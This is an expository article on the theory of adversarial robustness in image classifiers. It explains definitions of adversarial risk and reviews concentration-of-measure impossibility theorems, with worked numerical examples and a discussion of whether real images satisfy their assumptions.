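# Theoretical limits on classifiers robust to adversarial noise, and how far they apply to natural noise

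## What robustness to noise means

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Its robustness to noise is the extent to which the label stays correct when those values change. This depends heavily on the source of the change. Someone who knows the classifier can usually find a change, too small for a person to notice, that makes it err, while random changes many times larger usually don't change the label. Since about 2018, theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, every classifier is vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes. Whether those proofs also apply to ordinary noise, which nobody has chosen, is a separate question that requires careful definitions.

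Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio and co-authors observed it independently, and researchers on spam filtering had studied adversaries of this kind earlier, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Szegedy's group took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used a numerical optimiser that balanced keeping the change small against raising the network's score for the wrong label.

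MNIST consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced two small networks' accuracy on their training images from 100% to zero. Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation, 0.1, caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4 to 5% of images. At 1.0, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial changes were effective largely because they were fitted to one network. Examples built against the smaller network fooled it every time but fooled the larger one on only 6.6% of images.

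Newer models have the same weakness. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked a classifier of vegetable seeds built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. At a resolution of 400 × 400, a root-mean-square change of about a tenth of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Training the model on adversarial examples generated against it, known as adversarial training, only about doubled the change needed.

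### Terms and formulas

An image made of $d$ numbers is a point in the input space $\mathcal{X} = [0,1]^d$. Write $c(x)$ for the true label of $x$ and $h(x)$ for the classifier's label. The error set contains every input on which the two differ:

$$E = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : h(x) \neq c(x)\}.$$

If $D$ is the distribution that unaltered inputs come from, the clean risk is $\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in E]$, the ordinary error rate.

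A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is its ordinary length. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single number, so a bound on it limits how far each number can move but lets all of them move at once. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly treats both the norm and the radius as part of the specification, because "this classifier is robust" has no definite meaning without them.

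The adversarial risk is then the probability that an input has at least one misclassified point within the radius:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists\, x' : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x' \in E\big].$$

Leaving the input alone is one of the permitted changes, so adversarial risk can never be lower than clean risk.

Corruption robustness measures how well a classifier handles noise that no adversary chooses. It is defined as $\Pr_{x \sim q}[x \notin E]$, where $q$ is the distribution of inputs after a given kind of noise has acted on them and $E$ is the error set. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversarial risk also describes this set. Adversarial risk depends on how near the set comes to a typical image, while corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise lands in it. A thin region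 of errors right next to an image therefore counts heavily toward adversarial risk but barely lowers corruption robustness. The formula assumes, as the paper states explicitly, that the noise leaves the true label unchanged.

Corruption robustness is easier to measure than adversarial robustness. We can estimate it by sampling noisy images and counting the classifier's mistakes. Measuring adversarial robustness requires finding the nearest error in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a search that finds no error does not prove that none exists.

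Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3072$. A common radius is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means each value can change by up to eight brightness steps. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. The two bounds are still not interchangeable, because a Euclidean radius of 1.74 also allows one black pixel to turn white, a change of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ that exceeds the maximum-norm bound.

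Random noise is long by comparison. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, about 5.54 for $\sigma = 0.1$. Ford and colleagues added random noise of typical length 2.22 to one CIFAR-10 test image many times, and the network mislabeled 0.21% of the noisy copies as "frog". A deliberate search found an error 0.159 from the image, about one fourteenth of the noise's typical length.

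### Why the noise needs a bound

A useful definition of robustness must limit how noise can change an input. Without a limit, an adversary can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that correctly changes its label to "dog" counts as not robust. Since any input can be changed into any other, only a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust to arbitrary noise.

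Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can keep its label under any change to the input. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) both use this constant classifier as a warning that a robust classifier can be useless. On CIFAR-10, it would be right one time in ten. A theorem about the limits of robustness therefore has to specify how large a change it allows and how accurate the classifier must be.

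Noise can be bounded and still be too large for any classifier to withstand. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary with a maximum-norm radius of 1/2 can turn every image into the same flat grey. Whatever label the classifier gives to grey is wrong for images from every other class, so with ten equally common classes any classifier fails on at least 90% of images. Gourdeau and colleagues point out more generally that, on a bounded input space, requiring the label to stay the same throughout the radius eventually forces the function to be constant as the radius grows.

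The bound is meant to preserve the meaning of the input, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. On CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 8/255 does this fairly well. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that images altered by this much look like the originals, while changes of 32/255 are plainly visible and in many cases alter the true label. But a norm is a crude approximation of human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length leaves a speckled goldfinch. No single radius can treat both changes correctly, and true labels that change inside the allowed radius place further limits on robust classifiers.

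Other bounds are possible, and for security they are often more realistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intent and lists several rules an attacker might work under. The strictest requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Looser rules require only that the content be preserved or that the input not look suspicious, and the loosest allows any input. In the paper's example of preserved content, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match tries to get past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, changes the audience will not mind.

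Robustness can be defined even without a norm, provided that the classifier is judged against each image's own true label instead of the label of some original image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest of this kind, in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. An image counts only if all the human labellers agree that it is obviously one or the other, and the attacker succeeds only if the classifier gets it wrong.

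### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether the adversary succeeds depends on what the classifier's label on the altered input should agree with, a detail the literature often passes over. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use into three types. Let $x'$ be an altered version of $x$ within the radius.

- Prediction change: $h(x') \neq h(x)$. The classifier's label differs from the one it gave before.
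- Corrupted instance: $h(x') \neq c(x)$. The classifier's label differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: $h(x') \neq c(x')$. The classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself.

The definitions disagree in a toy problem where the input is a single brightness value between 0 and 1. The true label is "bright" from 0.5 upwards and "dim" below. The classifier says "bright" only from 0.6 upwards, so its error set is the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6. Each change in the table has size 0.04 and counts as an adversarial example under exactly one definition.

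| Change | Classifier's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 0.62 | dim, then bright | bright, then bright | yes | no | no |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | dim, then dim | bright, then dim | no | yes | no |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | dim, then dim | dim, then bright | no | no | yes |

The change from 0.58 to 0.62 corrects a mistake, but it counts as a successful attack if we check only whether the label changed.

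The three definitions also give different risks. If brightness is uniformly distributed and the radius is 0.05, the risk is 0.10 under prediction change, 0.15 under corrupted instance and 0.20 under error region. Moving the classifier's threshold to 0.5 makes it always right, so its error-region risk drops to zero. Its risk under the other two definitions is then 0.10, because a small change can still push inputs near 0.5 across the threshold.

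The gap between corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk can be much wider than this. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. When the true function is a parity function, its own error-region risk is 0, but Gourdeau and colleagues observe that its corrupted-instance risk is 1 at a radius of one bit, because flipping any one of the bits at those positions changes the true label.

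The definitions can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "true" only when all of a chosen set of bits are 1. Suppose the correct rule checks 5 bits, the learned rule checks 100, and the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, so the rule looks very robust. But making it wrong takes at most 6 flips. The attacker usually only has to set the correct rule's 5 bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "true" while the learned rule still answers "false".

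All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and no change within the radius alters the true label. The second condition alone is enough for the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions to agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge that the three are nearly equivalent in practice for accurate classifiers and small changes. Experimenters generally prefer the corrupted-instance version because it requires only the original image's label, whereas the error-region version requires a true label for an altered image that nobody has labelled. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses the corrupted-instance version. Unless qualified, "adversarial risk" here means the error-region version.

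The choice of definition matters more for theorems, since a theorem may concern exactly the cases where the definitions disagree. Tsipras and co-authors proved that in some learning problems no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Other theorems rest on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional distributions that nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. In those theorems, adversarial examples arise because the classifier already makes some errors. The first result seems to put accuracy in conflict with robustness, while the second seems to make accuracy a precondition for it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that the results don't contradict each other, because they use different definitions. Similarly, a claim that adversarial examples are inevitable "even for a perfect classifier"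 cannot be about the error region, since a perfect classifier has none. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, study the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach. This minimum can be above zero only because they require the classifier to give a perturbed input the original input's label.

### Adversarial, random and natural noise

Size alone does not separate the kinds of noise. What separates them is how the particular change gets selected.

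An adversary chooses noise based on the classifier $h$, while random noise comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on $h$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe the two as ends of a scale. At the random end, a single direction is drawn at random, and robustness is the distance along it at which the label changes. At the adversarial end, the adversary searches every direction for the shortest change that alters the label. Semi-random noise lies in between, with the adversary choosing the best direction from a limited set drawn at random. Another measure, probabilistic robustness, is the share of perturbations around an input that leave its label correct.

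Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure for altering inputs that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. An adversary who alters inputs after seeing the finished model doesn't produce a fixed distribution, because the alterations depend on the model.

Natural noise also does not depend on the classifier, but nobody has specified its distribution. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Many have an identifiable physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, motion blur from a moving camera, and frost from ice crystals on a lens. The paper's robustness measure averages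 accuracy over the corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world, whereas the adversarial measure uses the worst case. The corruptions are computer-generated imitations, so how informative the average is depends on which corruptions are chosen.

Natural noise can also be large. Adding 0.1 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes it by a Euclidean distance of 5.54, more than three times the largest change that the 8/255 bound allows. A person still sees the same picture, slightly brighter.

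## Impossibility theorems from high-dimensional geometry

An input is vulnerable at radius $\varepsilon$ if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the error set $E$. Together, these inputs form the $\varepsilon$-expansion of $E$:

$$E_\varepsilon = \{x : \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for some } x' \in E\}.$$

Clean risk is the probability of $E$, and adversarial risk is the probability of $E_\varepsilon$. So the lowest possible adversarial risk at a given clean risk depends on how slowly a set of that probability can grow. In many high-dimensional distributions, no set grows slowly. Five papers from 2018 used this fact to prove limits on classifiers. The limits apply to every kind of classifier, from neural networks to lookup tables, because the proofs don't depend on how the classifier assigns labels.

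### The expansion argument

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give the argument in its most general form. It needs only one fact about the data distribution, its concentration function $\alpha$. Take every set that holds at least half of the probability, expand each by a distance $b$, and see how much probability is still outside. The worst case is $\alpha(b)$:

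$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\Pr[A_b] : \Pr[A] \ge 1/2\}.$$

A distribution is concentrated if $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows. The definition starts from sets that hold half of the probability. A useful classifier's error set is much smaller, so the proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the clean risk is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$. Then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. If they did not, the set $S$ of inputs farther than $b_1$ from every error would hold at least half of the probability, and expanding $S$ by $b_1$ would miss at most $\alpha(b_1)$. The error set is too large to fit in what is missed, so some error would lie within $b_1$ of a point in $S$. That contradicts the definition of $S$.
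2. The expanded error set now holds more than half of the probability, so the definition of $\alpha$ applies to it directly. Expanding it by a further $b_2$ leaves out at most $\alpha(b_2)$. At radius $b_1 + b_2$, the adversarial risk is therefore at least $1 - \alpha(b_2)$.

Only $b_1$ depends on the clean risk, so a more accurate classifier lengthens only the first step. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error set or on the fact that it consists of errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the same proof works for any other set of inputs that a designer would want to avoid.

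### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

For Gaussian data, the slowest possible growth has an exact formula. Let each of the $d$ coordinates be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a set $A$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, then

$$\Pr[A_\varepsilon] \ge \Phi(a + \varepsilon).$$

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. Its name comes from an older theorem that a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. In Gaussian space, the half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) takes the place of the ball. It grows more slowly than any other set of the same probability, and the inequality is an equality for half-spaces.

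Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. Since $\Phi(-2.33) \approx 0.01$, its adversarial risk is at least $\Phi(\varepsilon - 2.33)$. This bound reaches one half at $\varepsilon = 2.33$, so the median distance from an input to the nearest error is at most 2.33. At $\varepsilon = 4.65$ the adversarial risk is at least 99%. The two-step argument gives the same figures with $b_1 = b_2 = 2.33$, so it is no weaker in the Gaussian case.

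A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. In that many dimensions, a typical point has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and two independent points are typically about 78 apart. For half of all inputs, the distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about 4% of the input's length.

The inequality does not depend on the number of coordinates, so the bound of 2.33 also holds in one dimension. There, a typical point is only about 1 from the origin, so 2.33 is comparatively far. Adding coordinates moves typical points farther from the origin but not farther from the errors. For example, if the errors fill the half-space where the first coordinate is above 2.33, a typical point can reach them by changing that coordinate by about 2.33, and the other 3,071 coordinates do not affect this distance.

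The limit on robustness rises very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the clean risk ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the limit on the median distance, from 2.33 to 4.75. A clean risk of one in a billion raises it to 6.00.

### Other distributions where errors are always near

Data on a sphere behave in much the same way. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification problem in which everything can be worked out. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must say which. They proved that if a model labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half but below 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

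$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The proof starts from an isoperimetric theorem of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. Of all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. When the dimension $d$ is large, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is close to Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, and a cap that holds even 1% of the sphere must extend almost to the equator. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, the formula gives an average distance to the error set of about 0.10.

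The experiments matched the theory closely. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million random test points. A search that moved only along the sphere, and so never changed the true label, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the network's true error rate were one in ten million, the average distance could be at most about 0.23 under the formula. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate.

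A simpler model in the same paper shows how such rare errors can be so close to every point. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The model is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. The squared length of a random point is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out and the model labels the point correctly. An adversary can cause an error by shifting some of that length onto coordinates with coefficients outside this range. After training on a million examples, most coefficients were outside the range, yet testing on random points found no errors.

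#### Lévy families and Hamming distance

The sphere and the Gaussian both belong to a much larger group. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension $d$, whose concentration functions satisfy

$$\alpha(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 d}$$

for fixed constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. Putting this into the two-step argument, Mahloujifar and colleagues find that a classifier with clean risk $r$ has adversarial risk of at least one half once the radius exceeds

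$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/r)}{k_2\, d}}.$$

The adversary needs an additional distance $b_2 = \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)/(k_2 d)}$ to reach an adversarial risk of $1-\gamma$. Both distances shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the clean risk stays fixed. The radius needed still goes to zero if the clean risk falls as the dimension grows, as long as it falls more slowly than exponentially in $d$.

When distances are scaled so that the diameter stays fixed, the unit cube, the unit ball, the group of rotations of $d$-dimensional space and the set of all orderings of $d$ objects are also normal Lévy families. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the geometry of the rotation group, but its result concerns one type of network with random weights rather than every classifier.

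The most useful new case was Hamming distance, which counts how many coordinates differ between two inputs and ignores how much they differ. If the coordinates are independent, a bound due to Talagrand applies whatever their individual distributions:

$$\Pr[E_b] \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/d}}{\Pr[E]}.$$

With $d = 3072$ and a clean risk of 1%, changing 128 coordinates (about 4%) is enough to make at least half of all inputs vulnerable, and changing 169 (about 6%) is enough for 99%. The uniformly random bit strings that Diochnos and colleagues studied are a special case. Applying the same bound to a training set, with each example as one coordinate, leads to limits on learning from tampered data.

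For Hamming distance, the number of changes grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the distances above shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Mahloujifar and colleagues explain that the results differ only in how distance is scaled. Two random bit strings differ in about $d/2$ places, so $\sqrt{d}$ changes are a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the typical distance. The ratio is also of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the Gaussian example, where the distance is fixed at 2.33 and typical lengths are about $\sqrt{d}$.

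#### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, starts from a condition on each class separately. It compares two measures of how far a distribution $\nu$ differs from the distribution $\mu$ of the class's inputs. The Wasserstein distance $W_2(\nu,\mu)$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)$ compares the probabilities themselves and ignores distance. The class satisfies a transport inequality with constant $\sigma$ if, for every $\nu$ that has a density relative to $\mu$,

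$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)}.$$

The proof applies this to two pieces of the class. One piece is the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, a share $r$ of the class. Restricting $\mu$ to a piece with probability $r$ gives a divergence of exactly $\ln(1/r)$. The other piece is the safe inputs, those farther than $\varepsilon$ from every error, with probability $s$ and divergence $\ln(1/s)$. The two pieces are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so moving probability from one to the other costs at least $\varepsilon$. Going by way of $\mu$ costs no more than the two inequalities allow:

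$$\varepsilon \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/r)} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/s)}.$$

Solving for $s$ gives the theorem. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0 = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/r)}$, the safe share of the class is at most

$$s \le \exp\left(-\frac{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 1% errors, this bound implies that half of the class is vulnerable at a radius of 4.21 and 99% at 6.07. The Gaussian inequality gives radii of 2.33 and 4.65, so this bound is weaker but applies more widely.

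Many distributions satisfy this condition. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions does, with $\sigma$ close to $R/\sqrt{d}$, which gives a bound of the same order as the concentric-spheres bound. So does any density that falls away from its peak at least as fast as a Gaussian in every direction. If a distribution satisfies the condition, it still does after being transformed by a function that stretches distances by a limited factor.

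Dohmatob calls $\sigma$ the "natural noise level", but it measures how much the inputs within a class vary, not blur or sensor noise. For a Gaussian class, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. A class that varies widely in one direction therefore gets a weak bound, even if it varies little in all the others.

### Theorems that do not need errors

The results so far put no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, because its error set is empty and so is the expansion of that set. Two of the 2018 papers avoid this by expanding, for each label, the set of inputs to which the classifier gives any other label. This set is large even for a perfect classifier, provided that no single label covers nearly all inputs.

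*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generative model, which draws a latent vector $z$ of $k$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and turns it into an image $g(z)$. The key premise is that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, where $L$ is a constant.

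Any classifier of images then divides up the latent space as well, and there the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies. Write $\Phi(a_i)$ for the probability that an image gets a label other than $i$. Expanding that set by $t$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(a_i + t)$. The increase consists of images with label $i$ that are within $t$ of a different label. Adding up over the labels gives

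$$\Pr[\text{a change of size at most } Lt \text{ alters the label}] \ge \sum_i \big[\Phi(a_i + t) - \Phi(a_i)\big].$$

If no label covers more than half of the images, the right-hand side is at least $1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-t^2/2}$. At $t = 2$ that is 83%, which the paper rounds down to 0.8. The full sum gives a stronger bound at the same $t$, 95% for two equally common labels and over 99% for ten. More labels make the classifier easier to fool, and the upper limit on the median change needed falls from $0.67L$ with two equally common labels to $0.36L$ with ten.

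Whether a change of $2L$ is small depends on the length of the image vectors. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, which is about $\sqrt{k}$, the change is small when $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{k}$. The relevant dimension is that of the latent vector, so a million-pixel image that a generator makes from 100 numbers counts as 100-dimensional.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider adversaries that can leave the set of images the generator can produce. This freedom can only help the adversary, but a classifier that first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make keeps at least half of the robustness it had on generated images. Another of their theorems explains why one change can fool several models, as Szegedy's group had sometimes observed. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images and no label is too common, then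 for at least 96% of images, a single change of size at most $3L$ alters both classifiers' labels.

#### Bounded densities on the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, instead make an assumption about density. Let the inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and let $U$ be the largest value of one class's probability density. Since the cube has volume 1, $U$ is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube.

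The Gaussian inequality carries over to the cube through a map that applies $\Phi$ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector, which gives a uniform distribution on the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, so a Gaussian step of length $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ becomes a step of at most $\varepsilon$ in the cube. The points within $\varepsilon$ of any set with volume $\Phi(a)$ therefore have a volume of at least $\Phi(a + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$.

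Now choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube has volume at least one half. Expanding it by $\varepsilon$ leaves a safe region with a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. The class can put no more than $U$ times that volume into the safe region, so the share of the class that is either misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of a different label is at least

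$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}$ here, but the lemma behind it supports only the exponent above, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use.

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the subtracted term is $0.0432/6.283 \approx 0.0069$, so at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable in any dimension. But a distance of 1, spread evenly over an image, changes each value less as the dimension grows. The change is 4.6 brightness steps out of 255 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and two thirds of a step for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image.

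A class with $U = 1$ fills the whole cube, so any other class must overlap it. In a more sensible case, ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, which gives $U = 10$ and a bound of 93% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Moderate increases in $U$ have little effect, since even $U = 10^6$ only raises the radius needed for a 99% bound to about 2.24.

But $U$ can easily be far larger than that. Suppose a class uses only the middle half of each coordinate's range. In 3,072 dimensions its density is $2^{3072}$, and the bound stays below zero until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26, nearly half of the cube's diagonal. The theorem therefore depends on its density premise, and whether images meet it is an empirical question.

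The same paper has a version for the unit sphere, where the bound is

$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

and $V$ is the class's largest density relative to an even spread. With $V = 1$ and 500 dimensions, moving 0.1 along the surface is enough to fool the classifier on about 95% of the class. Another version limits how many numbers the adversary may change instead of how far. For a class with $U = 1$ in 3,072 dimensions, 128 changed numbers are enough for 99%.

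### The maximum norm

Most of these bounds use Euclidean distance, while many experiments use the maximum norm, which limits the largest change to any one coordinate. A change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ changes each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, so every Euclidean bound also holds in the maximum norm at the same radius. This helps little on the unit cube, where a maximum-norm radius of 1 already lets an adversary replace the whole image, and experiments use radii such as 8/255, about 0.03.

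A better proof could not strengthen the bound much, since Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets expand almost as slowly as it allows. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube and a classifier only checks whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, half of the inputs must move more than 0.25, in either norm, to change class. A change of 8/255 is enough for only about 6% of them, however many dimensions there are.

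Having many classes helps the adversary here too. If 1,000 classes divide the cube equally and fill it evenly, and the classifier assigns no label to more than 1/1,000 of the cube, a sharper form of the bound implies that at least 23% of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable at 8/255.

Dohmatob states a much stronger result for the maximum norm, in which the radius an adversary needs shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, but this result cannot hold in general. Suppose a class is Gaussian with unit variance and the classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33. A typical input then needs a change of about 2.33 in that coordinate, and changing the others does not help the adversary. The proof gets an inequality between the maximum and Euclidean norms backwards, but the Euclidean theorem does not depend on that step.

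### What "no classifier" covers

The theorems sound alike in summary, but they concern different sets of classifiers and count different things as a successful attack.

| Theorem | Data distribution | Distance | Adversarial example | Clean errors needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Euclidean | Error region | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution, such as independent coordinates | Any in which the distribution is concentrated, including Hamming | Error region | Yes, more than $\alpha(b_1)$ |
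| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies a transport inequality | Euclidean, or along the data surface | Corrupted instance | Yes, within the class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Prediction change | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded class density on the sphere or cube | Along the surface of the sphere; Euclidean or number of changes on the cube | Corrupted instance | No |

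The concentric-spheres result limits the robustness only of classifiers that get some positive share of the inner sphere wrong. It does not cover an optimal classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as doing so. A rule that checks whether the input's length is below 1.15 labels both spheres perfectly. Gilmer's group also got a perfect model by training the ellipsoid network on unlimited fresh data.

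The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues has a slightly broader version of the same exemption. It covers only classifiers whose clean risk is above $\alpha(b_1)$. A classifier with a lower risk is exempt at that radius, although the theorem will cover it at a larger $b_1$ if $\alpha$ keeps falling. Dohmatob's theorem applies to each class separately, so if a classifier is always right about cats but sometimes wrong about dogs, the theorem gives a bound only for dogs.

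The theorem on generative models covers every way of labelling the images, but its strength depends on how common each label is. It places no limit on a classifier that gives every image the same label, because the sum in the bound is then zero. The theorem on the cube covers every classifier that assigns a label to every point, but only for classes whose label takes up at most half of the volume. With two classes, a classifier can protect one by assigning its label to most of the cube, but this makes the other class more vulnerable.

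Shafahi and colleagues also mention that a classifier may avoid the impossibility result if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It can then leave most of the cube unlabelled, so that no other class is close by. An adversary could still push images into the unlabelled region, where the classifier would give no answer rather than a wrong one.

The theorem is also harder to interpret because it covers perfect classifiers. In the earlier example of ten classes that fill the cube evenly, at least 93% of each class lies within distance 1 of a point that a perfect classifier labels differently, but that label is correct at that point. The theorem counts these cases as attacks only because it uses the corrupted-instance definition.

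The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to any labelling, including the labels that people give. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small changes would also fool people on any image classification task. If people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator, and the theorem would not apply to them. Fawzi and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

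All five theorems prove that there is a nearby point that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently, but they do not show how to find such a point. Shafahi and colleagues allow that the search might be too hard in practice. Because the theorems bound only the distance to the nearest such point, they do not directly limit corruption robustness.

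## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

Most of these theorems assume that the data are spread out, for example evenly over a sphere or with a density that never exceeds a set limit. Images may not meet this assumption, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and photographs therefore take up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel settings.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the cube bound guarantees nothing once a class's highest density, $U$, passes about 145. In 3,072 dimensions, a class needs almost no structure to reach that density. If a class fills the cube evenly, except that every value stays at least half a brightness step (out of 255) below the maximum, its density is already about 415.

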